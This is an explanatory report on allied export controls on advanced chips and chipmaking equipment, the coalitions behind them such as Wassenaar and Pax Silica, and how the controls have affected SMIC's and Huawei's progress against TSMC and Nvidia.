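# Chip export controls among allied governments and the relocation of TSMC's advanced factories

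## How advanced chips are made and which countries make them

Since 2022 the United States, later joined by several other governments, has restricted which advanced computer chips and chipmaking machines companies in China can buy. These restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid selling an item to certain countries or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. No single treaty binds the governments that apply them. Even Pax Silica, the declaration on AI and chip supply chains that Washington launched in December 2025, is non-binding, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. Over the same years some of these governments have competed for chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips at its plants in Taiwan. The United States and Japan have paid subsidies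 to bring part of that production to their own countries, and the United States has also used tariffs to do so.

TSMC makes chips in Taiwan, the United States, Japan and China and is building a plant in Germany. It has no chip factory in South Korea, although people often include the country when they list the places TSMC is moving to. South Korea matters because two of its own companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Samsung also competes with TSMC in making processors for other firms, but it is far behind.

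How a chip is made determines which governments can block its sale and which factories can move. This section follows one example, Blackwell, a family of AI accelerators from the American company Nvidia. An AI accelerator is a unit of processor and memory chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need.

### Design, foundries and nodes

The first step in making an AI accelerator such as Nvidia's Blackwell is design, which American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, which the Elcano Royal Institute attributes mainly to American firms like Synopsys and to Germany's Siemens. Reliable market shares for accelerator design are scarce, but purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) give an indirect measure because almost every large accelerator uses it. According to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), Nvidia is the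 largest buyer of HBM and Google the fastest-growing.

Chips are made in factories called fabs, on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each of which can hold hundreds of chips. A company that makes chips to other companies' designs is a foundry, and its customers are called "fabless". Nvidia, for example, designs chips but owns no factory that could make them. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) traces how this division of labour grew over several decades as American firms invested in design and Taiwanese foundries invested in production. Intel and Samsung still design and manufacture their own chips.

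Every chip design targets a particular node, or generation of chipmaking process. Companies name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process, but the number has long since stopped measuring anything on the chip. The labels are also inconsistent. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a process it sells as 4 nm but counts in its 5 nm generation, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains.

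The leading edge is the newest node in volume production anywhere at a given date, which in late 2026 is 2 nm. Intel and Samsung reached it before TSMC, with a laptop processor and a phone processor on the market in the first quarter of the year, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC (2026) reports that 2 nm chips brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter. By the third quarter their share was 8%, compared with 33% for 3 nm and 28% for 5 nm, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, on the Korean news site iNews24. TSMC (2026) defines "advanced" as 7 nm and newer, a much wider category than the leading edge.

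Blackwell, though important, is two generations behind the leading edge. Phone and laptop chips tend to move to a new node first, and large AI processors follow. A politician's promise to bring home "the most advanced chips" is therefore ambiguous, because today's AI usually doesn't run on chips made on the newest node.

TrendForce, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, or nearly $40.2 billion, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's largest foundry, SMIC, at 5.4% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk). For the third quarter, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* has TSMC at 75%, Samsung at 6% and SMIC at 5%. IDC (2026) expected a much lower share for TSMC, 44% for the year, because it measures a broader market that includes companies making their own non-memory chips.

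These figures don't measure Taiwan's share of advanced chips, because they cover old nodes as well as new ones, include what TSMC makes abroad, and are based on revenue, which price increases have raised. The usual figure for Taiwan's share is about 90% of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory). The Stimson Center repeats it without giving a source or saying which nodes count as most advanced, so it is best read as "nearly all". The true share could well be somewhat lower now that Samsung and Intel both sell 2 nm products and TSMC produces chips in Arizona.

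### Printing the wafer

TSMC makes the physical chips from the design. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* for 2025 from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important machines in the process. Most of these steps repeat one cycle. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases then etch away the excess material. For some layers, a beam of ions also tunes the electrical properties of the silicon. The remaining resist comes off, and the cycle starts again for the next layer.

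Lithography sets the limit on how small the circuits can be. The relation is the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest structure the machine can print, λ the wavelength of its light, NA the numerical aperture (how well the optics gather and focus that light), and k₁ a factor for everything else that engineers can optimise. The older machines use deep ultraviolet light, or DUV. The best of them work at a wavelength of 193 nm and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, a fairly ambitious value, such an immersion machine prints structures of about 43 nm. The newer machines use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, at 13.5 nm. Their numerical aperture is only 0.33, but the short wavelength more than makes up for it, and the same k₁ gives about 12 nm. (ASML's latest EUV machines, with an aperture of 0.55,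 get to roughly 7 nm. A "2 nm" chip has no 2 nm lines on it.)

A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 43 nm with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a technique called multiple patterning. This requires more masks and more steps, and creates more chances to spoil the wafer. Chipmakers everywhere also still use DUV, because it prints the less demanding layers even on advanced chips. A control that blocked only EUV machines would therefore slow a Chinese chipmaker but not stop it.

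### Why the suppliers are hard to replace

ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. In 2025 it shipped 48 of them, along with 131 immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The low volume of EUV machines partly explains why no other company has copied them. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, and it says the engineering behind its newest light source goes back 25 years. It buys from 5,100 suppliers, some of which are the only source of a key component, and develops its projection optics with the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. A rival would have to reproduce much of that network as well as the machine.

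In DUV, unlike EUV, ASML competes with two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon. The Dutch government can therefore cut off China's access to new EUV machines by itself, but if it acted alone on DUV, a Chinese buyer could turn to Japan.

Japan's other strengths attract less notice. The Elcano Royal Institute ranks the country first in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery but gives no percentages. In the cycle above, Japanese firms are strongest in the steps before and after exposure. Tokyo Electron builds the machines that coat the wafer with resist and develop it afterwards, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make the resist, and Shin-Etsu and Sumco make the wafers. These products cost far less than a lithography machine but are hard to replace, because a fab's engineers tune hundreds of steps around the behaviour of one chemical, and a trace of impurity can ruin a batch. Switching supplier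 means testing the whole process again. American companies, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, hold a similar position in deposition, etching and inspection.

TSMC is also hard to replace because customers pay for its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. A foundry with a 40% yield needs twice as many wafers, and twice the machine time, to deliver the same number of working chips as a foundry with an 80% yield. Samsung and Intel buy their machines from the same suppliers as TSMC. Intel bought the first of ASML's newest EUV model, and both companies reached the market with 2 nm products before TSMC did, but customers have mostly stayed with TSMC. Counterpoint Research regards better yield at 2 nm as the key to Samsung's winning advanced orders.

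High yield comes from practice and from having suppliers close by. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry, covering design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing. It argues that other countries find it difficult to reproduce this closeness and the steady flow of specialised workers. This seems to explain why TSMC leads today, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that TSMC will stay ahead, because TechInsights describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, and customers who can't get enough from TSMC have a reason to help its competitors improve.

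The whole industry is similarly concentrated. The Elcano Royal Institute reports more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. China controls some of them. Its companies supply almost all gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need, and Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. China also refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, some of which are used in the magnets inside ASML's machines. Other chokepoints are in countries with no part in the dispute. Qatar produces 34% of the world's helium, which fabs need to operate, and had to halt production in 2026 because of the war in Iran. A government that restricts exports at a chokepoint it controls therefore risks retaliation at one controlled by another country.

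### Memory, packaging and the finished server

A Blackwell processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips, right beside the processor. The more HBM an accelerator has, the larger the AI model it can hold before engineers have to split the model across several accelerators.

South Korea dominates high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the figures are rounded and total 101%). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein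 based its estimate on export statistics from the Korean provinces where the two companies make and package their memory. The method is rough, but it does show that the companies' production, and not just their head offices, is in South Korea.

Chinese firms have got further in ordinary memory than in HBM. In the third quarter, the leading one, CXMT, took 9% of world revenue from DRAM, the type of memory chip from which HBM is built, up from 5% a year before, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Counterpoint's HBM figures list no Chinese company. Catching up may become harder because the newest generation, HBM4, requires skill in making logic chips as well as memory. Each stack sits on a base die, a chip that connects the memory to the processor. Samsung makes this die on its own 4 nm process, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026).

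In basic packaging, manufacturers cut up the wafer and put each chip in a protective case with electrical contacts. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, most of this work and the related testing takes place in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico. Accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins finished logic and memory chips into one unit with very dense connections between them. The most important method for AI is TSMC's CoWoS, which is centred in Taiwan. Demand has exceeded supply. IDC reported in March 2026 that TSMC had raised its monthly target to 125,000 wafers for CoWoS, alongside 165,000 wafers for the 3 nm process, and that some excess packaging orders were going to other firms.

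Packaging is easy to overlook when a government celebrates a new fab. Without an advanced packaging plant nearby, the fab's owner must ship the wafers elsewhere, quite possibly to Taiwan, to be packaged before the chips can be used in an AI system.

In the last step, contract manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers with cooling, power supplies and network links. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron lead here as well, but they have plants in several countries and can move this work much more easily than TSMC can move a fab.

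### Licences, and two separate questions

At nearly every stage of this chain, a government can require an export licence, which is official permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer. For example, ASML's immersion DUV machines already needed a Dutch licence, and in November 2025 the European Union extended the requirement to sellers in all its member states. How restrictive a licence requirement is depends on how officials treat applications. Applicants have a real chance of approval under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, which for most sellers comes close to a ban.

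Export controls can also target specific buyers. When the US Commerce Department puts a company or institution on its Entity List, sellers need a licence to supply it with goods covered by American export rules, including goods they could otherwise ship freely. The US government can also change its licensing policy for an existing product. In December 2025 it authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to approved customers in China. Until then, the most powerful chip Nvidia could legally sell there was a restricted model, the H20.

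These export controls determine who may buy chips. Where the chips are made is a separate question, though it involves the same governments and often the same firms. A seller needs American permission to send an advanced TSMC accelerator chip to China whether the chip was made in Arizona or Taiwan. The Arizona chip needs it because it is exported from the United States, and the Taiwanese chip because the United States applies its export law to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Moving production of the chip to Arizona therefore does not change who may buy it. Even if the controls on China worked perfectly, American companies would still depend on Taiwan for their chips, and an earthquake or a blockade would cut them off. Governments use subsidies and tariffs to address that dependence, while Taiwan's government limits what TSMC may take abroad.

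## Which governments coordinate chip export controls

A licence requirement in one country achieves little if a Chinese buyer can order an equivalent machine from another. If Washington stops Applied Materials from selling a deposition tool, the buyer may well turn to Tokyo Electron in Japan. Governments coordinate export controls when they adjust their own rules, or their handling of licence applications, to those of other governments so that a buyer refused in one country is also refused in the others. They can do this through a treaty or a private understanding.

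Three different arrangements are described as coordination on chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a standing body of 42 states that agrees lists of sensitive goods by consensus. The American, Japanese and Dutch controls of 2022 to 2025 are separate national rules, which the three governments aligned in private talks. These rules impose almost all the restrictions that stop chipmaking machines from reaching China. Pax Silica is a public declaration about AI supply chains.

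### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee in Paris in which any member could veto another member's sale of a listed product to the Soviet bloc. They closed it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with Russia as a member and without the veto over sales. Neither China nor Taiwan has ever belonged to it.

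Each year experts from the member states propose changes to a list of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), and the members adopt those that nobody opposes. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. For the more sensitive goods, a government that refuses a sale tells the others. Another member may still approve the same sale, and only has to notify the rest within 60 days. These commitments are political, and a member that ignores them faces no penalty.

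The list covers some chipmaking machines, including EUV, but it missed the immersion DUV machines that Chinese chipmakers rely on. Its lithography entry applied to machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or that can print features of 45 nm or less. The list requires this feature size to be calculated with the Rayleigh formula, with k₁ fixed at 0.35. The result for an immersion machine is 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, so it falls outside the control, although engineers routinely print finer patterns with it.

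All 42 members, including Russia, must agree to change such an entry. Russia has been under Western chip sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so it has a strong reason to refuse. Officials in several member governments blame Russia for the lack of major additions since then, but the deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't check which members blocked which proposals.

Members that wanted newer technology on the list have therefore acted outside the arrangement. In 2024 Britain, Germany and the United States, among others, introduced national controls on quantum computers and on technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design that chipmakers use at 2 nm. As an incentive, the United States lets American companies ship these items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls.

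*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, warns against simply bringing back something like CoCom. It argues that CoCom's controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. In the best-known case, a Toshiba subsidiary sold Moscow machines for milling quiet submarine propellers in the early 1980s. Japan prosecuted the company, and the US Congress shut it out of the American market for three years. CoCom had a veto but no penalties of its own, so the heaviest punishment came from the market power of one member.

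### The American rules and the lists that followed

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and of the means to make them. On the chip side, the rules covered accelerators that combined high processing power with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which caught Nvidia's A100 and H100. On the manufacturing side, sellers needed a licence to supply Chinese fabs that made any of the following:

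- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and newer
- DRAM at 18 nm or less
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

Licence applications for exports to Chinese-owned fabs of this kind faced a presumption of denial. The rules also barred American citizens and residents from supporting these fabs without a licence, regardless of who made the equipment.

These rules immediately hurt Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, while their Japanese and Dutch competitors could go on selling. The United States had acted first and now needed Japan and the Netherlands to adopt restrictions too. On 27 January 2023, officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. None of the governments published a text, so outsiders know of the understanding from press reports and the national rules that followed. It is unclear whether Japan or the Netherlands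 received anything in return.

Japan's rules came into force first. From 23 July 2023 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry required licences for 23 types of equipment, used for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The ordinance applies to every destination and doesn't name China, but it offers simpler procedures for 42 trusted countries and regions, which don't include China.

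The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers some deposition equipment, as well as immersion DUV machines that can align one layer on another to within 1.5 nm. Alignment matters because multiple patterning, which lets a chipmaker do without EUV, works only if successive exposures land in the right place. The threshold fell at ASML's NXT:2000i, and the rule did not cover older immersion machines. EUV needed no new rule because ASML's most advanced systems had been excluded from China since 2019, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

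The three governments have since extended their lists several times, usually on different dates. In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-exchange criterion for chips, because Nvidia had designed versions for China with slower links. The same update applied American law to two of ASML's older immersion models when the buyer was an advanced Chinese fab. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing those models itself, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences. Japan added scanning electron microscopes, which fabs use for inspection, to its list that same month. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time, listed 24 more types of equipment and added 140 entities to its Entity List. The Netherlands began controlling certain measuring and inspection machines on 1 April 2025.

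Export controls bind companies through national law, so ASML or Tokyo Electron commits an offence if it ships a listed machine without a licence. The governments have no published obligations to one another on these controls. Each decides alone what to list and which licence applications to approve, and could in principle repeal its rules at any time.

A government that did so would have to consider American countermeasures. In December 2024 the United States extended its own law to a range of foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, whose controls it accepted as equivalent. It did not exempt equipment from South Korea or Taiwan. The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would write this pressure on allies into law.

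Pressure to change export controls goes only from the United States to its partners. In December 2025, the United States loosened its controls on chips by allowing H200 sales to China, while still asking its partners to tighten theirs on chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands had no vote in the decision. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets it as a policy of letting China buy technology that a newer generation has already overtaken, so that the sales fund the next American advance. If so, the partners are helping to enforce a strategy that the United States can change without them.

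### Brussels and the member states

The European Union divides export control decisions between the European Commission and member states. The Commission updates a common list of dual-use goods, which normally adopts what Wassenaar and similar bodies have agreed, and national authorities issue or refuse the licences. A member state may also, for public security reasons, control goods that are not on the common list, and other members may then require licences for the same goods on the basis of that national listing. The Netherlands used this power in 2023. For two years, a machine that needed a licence for export from Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, might not have needed one for export from another EU country.

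The November 2025 update largely closed that gap. The Commission added to the common list items that many members already controlled nationally but that Wassenaar had failed to adopt. This was a change for the EU, which had previously waited for the international bodies. The Commission still has no say over individual sales. Dutch officials, for example, decide whether ASML can ship an immersion machine to Shanghai.

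### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan stands outside Wassenaar but models its control list on the EU's. In June 2025 its International Trade Administration added 601 foreign entities to a separate list of restricted buyers, including Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and the foundry SMIC. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to sell them controlled goods. For TSMC this changed fairly little, because American rules had already ended its sales to Huawei in 2020. The listing probably matters more to the smaller Taiwanese firms that supply materials, equipment parts and cleanroom construction, and that had less reason to worry about American law. It also gives Taiwan's prosecutors a Taiwanese offence to charge. (Taiwan's limits on the technology that its chipmakers may take abroad are a different policy with a different purpose.)

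South Korea, a Wassenaar member, licenses exports of strategic goods to all destinations. Unlike Japan, which lists 23 types of equipment, and Taiwan, which names Huawei, it has no comparable published list aimed at chip sales to China. Most of the restrictions that matter to its memory makers are American. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, Korean firms curbed memory chip sales and plant upgrades in China after direct pressure from Washington. The American rule of December 2024 also covered high-bandwidth memory made in Korea.

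American pressure on South Korea works because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory fabs in China and need American permission to bring in new equipment. Washington withdrew their open-ended authorisations at the end of 2025 and replaced them with annual approvals. South Korea's participation in the controls therefore depends much more on what its companies could lose than on Korean law.

### Chip 4 and Pax Silica

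In an earlier effort, the United States proposed a group in March 2022 with the main Asian chip producers, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which the press named "Chip 4". South Korea hesitated because China was its companies' largest market and the site of some of their fabs. Senior officials from all four met by video in February 2023 to discuss warning one another of supply disruptions, but the meeting produced no joint export controls. The group also did not include the Netherlands, so it had no control over exports of EUV lithography machines.

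Pax Silica has more members and covers a broader subject. Seven governments signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The list comes from *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Some accounts, including the Elcano Royal Institute's, count the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, but Asia Times reports that both attended the summit without signing.

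Pax Silica had 24 signatories by 26 June 2026. Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026) lists them all, including India, Sweden, Germany, the EU, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and El Salvador. Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August. Some of the larger numbers in circulation come from a separate statement on AI opportunity, which concerns the spread of AI and its infrastructure and has 35 signatories.

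The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and does not contain the words "export" or "China". Its language is noncommittal, with signatories who "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". They declare a shared vision of closer economic partnership, from minerals refining to AI models, and say they want to reduce excessive dependencies and counter dumping and overcapacity. The closest they come to a promise is saying they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

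One sentence of the declaration comes close to export controls: the signatories call it important to work together on enforcing "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies". The word "respective" means that each government keeps whatever policy it has, and one with no chip controls has nothing to enforce. The declaration lists no goods or restricted destinations and sets no voting procedure or penalty. If a signatory sold China every machine it could make, it would be hard to identify a clause it had broken, though the sales would go against the spirit of the text.

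Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told Politico that it commits the members to a process of "aligning our export controls" and their screening of foreign investment, according to remarks quoted by Asia Times. The governments may have discussed such a process, but they did not sign an agreement to pursue one.

A smaller group came somewhat closer to coordinating export controls on 15 November 2026, when the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten governments adopted a common definition of sensitive technologies, covering goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capability whose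 theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

The definition is useful because governments must agree on what needs protection before they can write a common control list. But a customs officer could not apply it, because the San Francisco text has no figures like the 1.5 nm alignment figure in the Dutch list. The declaration creates no trade prohibitions or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign it, so a control list that the ten signers drew up would not bind the only maker of EUV machines.

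Beijing nevertheless treats the initiative as a blockade. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signers an "exclusive small circle". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far.

Bean singles out PaxPass, a system for verifying and tracking cargo that the State Department wants to test in Panama. The project could matter for export controls because its data might help officials notice diverted AI chips. The department has offered up to $50 million for it, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money.

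### Eight governments compared

The coalition of governments that restricts China's access to chips is easier to identify from national rules than from signed agreements. The table compares the two.

| Government | Main chokepoint | Own controls affecting China | Pax Silica status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerator design, design software, deposition, etching and inspection machines | China-specific rules on chips, memory and equipment since October 2022; Entity List | Founding signatory; signed in San Francisco |
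| Netherlands | EUV machines, most immersion DUV machines | No EUV sales since 2019; national list since September 2023, later extended | Signed June 2026; absent from San Francisco |
| Japan | Photoresist, wafers, coating machines, some DUV machines | 23 types of equipment since July 2023, later extended | Founding signatory; signed in San Francisco |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | General licensing of strategic goods; no published China-specific chip list | Founding signatory; signed in San Francisco |
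| Taiwan | Leading-edge fabs, advanced packaging | General control list; Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers since June 2025 | Endorsed the principles in January 2026; has not signed |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for EUV machines | National additions in July 2024; EU common list | Signed June 2026; absent from San Francisco |
| European Union | None of its own; sets the common list | Common list, extended in November 2025; members decide on licences | Signed June 2026; absent from San Francisco |
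| United Kingdom | Processor designs from Arm | National additions in April 2024 | Founding signatory; signed in San Francisco |

Only the United States names China as the target of its equipment and chip rules. The Japanese, Dutch, German and British lists formally apply to all or nearly all destinations, and officials treat destinations differently when they handle licence applications. This gives those governments some diplomatic cover, but it also makes their strictness hard to judge from outside, because the published lists don't show how many licences officials grant.

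### Two hard cases

Taiwan is the clearest mismatch in the table. The Stimson Center calls it "perhaps the most indispensable partner" of the United States in AI and semiconductors, but Taiwan has not signed the declaration. Its absence from the State Department's list of participants before the first summit led to talk of a snub. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Helberg replied that Taiwan "was at the table" and took part in the sessions on manufacturing and chips.

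On 27 January 2026 the two sides signed a joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles and agreed to coordinate closely with the signatories. Lin (2026) notes in *Lai*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, that the statement left open whether Taiwan would ever sign the declaration. Taiwan took part in the second summit in June as a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

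Diplomacy is the obvious explanation for Taiwan's absence from Pax Silica. The United States and most other signatories don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and signing alongside it would anger Beijing. According to an analysis on the Washington International Trade Association (WITA) website, diplomacy is only part of the reason, and Pax Silica brings together the countries that control whatever currently limits the growth of AI. Memory is the tightest bottleneck, which would help explain why South Korea is a founder and Taiwan is outside.

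The argument is clever but not very convincing. TSMC's advanced packaging has also been short of capacity, so Taiwan would have been the first choice for an initiative that picked its members by bottleneck. Lin reports that Helberg, the under secretary, said in late December that signing could come later if the two sides agreed on a text that suited Taiwan, which suggests that the obstacle was simply the wording.

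Taiwan's missing signature makes little difference to export controls. Taiwan belongs to the coalition because it restricts sales to Huawei and SMIC under its own law. Kazakhstan's signature on the declaration adds nothing to the controls, since the country holds no chokepoint in advanced chipmaking that it could close to Chinese buyers.

The Netherlands is difficult for another reason. It has signed the declaration and applies strict controls, but it is fighting the United States, its main partner, over additional ones. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June 2026. Gore-Langton reports that he had travelled there mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, because the bill would let the United States stop ASML from selling and servicing less advanced machines in China. The Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad put those machines at about a fifth of ASML's expected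 revenue for the year.

The Dutch government said it waited six months because it wanted to move together with its European partners, and the European Commission signed on the same day. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a way to contribute to supply security and Europe's technological sovereignty, and does not mention export controls. Gore-Langton suggests that the Dutch cabinet also hoped to show it was a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

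On the definition used here, the Netherlands remains near the centre of the coalition, although it disagrees about how far the control list should extend and whose officials should decide. It blocks EUV machines entirely, requires licences for the better immersion machines and has tightened its list more than once after Washington did. American policymakers who favour the bill still see a loophole, because American engineers need a licence to service machines in an advanced Chinese fab, while ASML's engineers may do so wherever Dutch rules allow. The coalition is practically complete for EUV machines, since one government controls the only supply, but the partners have not settled on a common rule for older DUV machines and their maintenance.

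## What the controls have done to China's chip industry

Supporters and opponents of the controls often cite accurate figures that measure different things. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, yet the transistors on its best chips are still less densely packed than those on chips TSMC began selling in 2020. Whether the controls have succeeded depends on their aim. A government may want to deny China leading-edge chips, or only to keep it some years behind. It may care most about the total computing power that Chinese AI developers can use, wherever the chips are. Or it may want its own companies to keep their lead, in which case their lost sales count against the policy even if Chinese companies lose more.

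The controls have achieved their aim of denial at the leading edge, where no Chinese foundry makes 3 nm or 2 nm chips in volume. Denial is the easiest aim to check, because judging the others requires comparing what China has done with what it would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe.

### SMIC's best process

SMIC's most advanced process in volume production is N+3, an enhanced version of its 7 nm process. Huawei uses it for a phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and for its latest Ascend AI accelerators, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. SMIC meant N+3 to perform like a 5 nm process, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, which reports a teardown of a Kirin 9030, found it well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square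 millimetre. The TSMC 3 nm process used for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, fits 224 million into the same area.

SMIC got this far without EUV by using multiple patterning on DUV machines. A TechInsights analyst quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* expects serious yield problems. SMIC doesn't publish its yield. The "below 50%" figure in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* is an assumption in a scenario, though people sometimes repeat it as a measurement.

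Poor yield hurts AI chips far more than phone chips, because they are bigger. In the simplest model, where defects fall on the wafer at random,

Y = e^(−D × A)

Y is the yield, or the share of chips that work, D is the number of defects per unit of area, and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for an earlier Kirin phone chip of 137 mm². With the same density of defects, only about 12% of 800 mm² chips would work, and Nvidia's largest processors are roughly that size. Huawei seems to have designed around the problem by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm², which on the same assumptions raises the yield of each piece from 18% to 35%.

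Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, argues in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026) that the attention to nodes is misplaced and that what matters is whether the whole system reaches the performance it needs. Huawei's products lend this some support. The company already sells a system that links 384 accelerators and plans one with 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But a system built from weaker chips needs more of them, so the problem becomes making enough chips.

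Forecasts of when China will catch up differ a good deal. In *Huawei announces 5nm*, Hutcheson (2025) extrapolated from Huawei's recent pace and predicted that China would catch up in 2031. A later teardown of the Kirin 9030 suggests that Huawei had not fully reached 5 nm. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, by which time TSMC plans to be making 1.4 nm chips.

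### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI compares the two companies in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. It divides each accelerator's arithmetic speed by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The 2028 row is based on the assumption that Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Epoch AI's median estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
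|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2028 | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's output for 2026 comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. Its best chip is rated at about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which puts it about four years behind.

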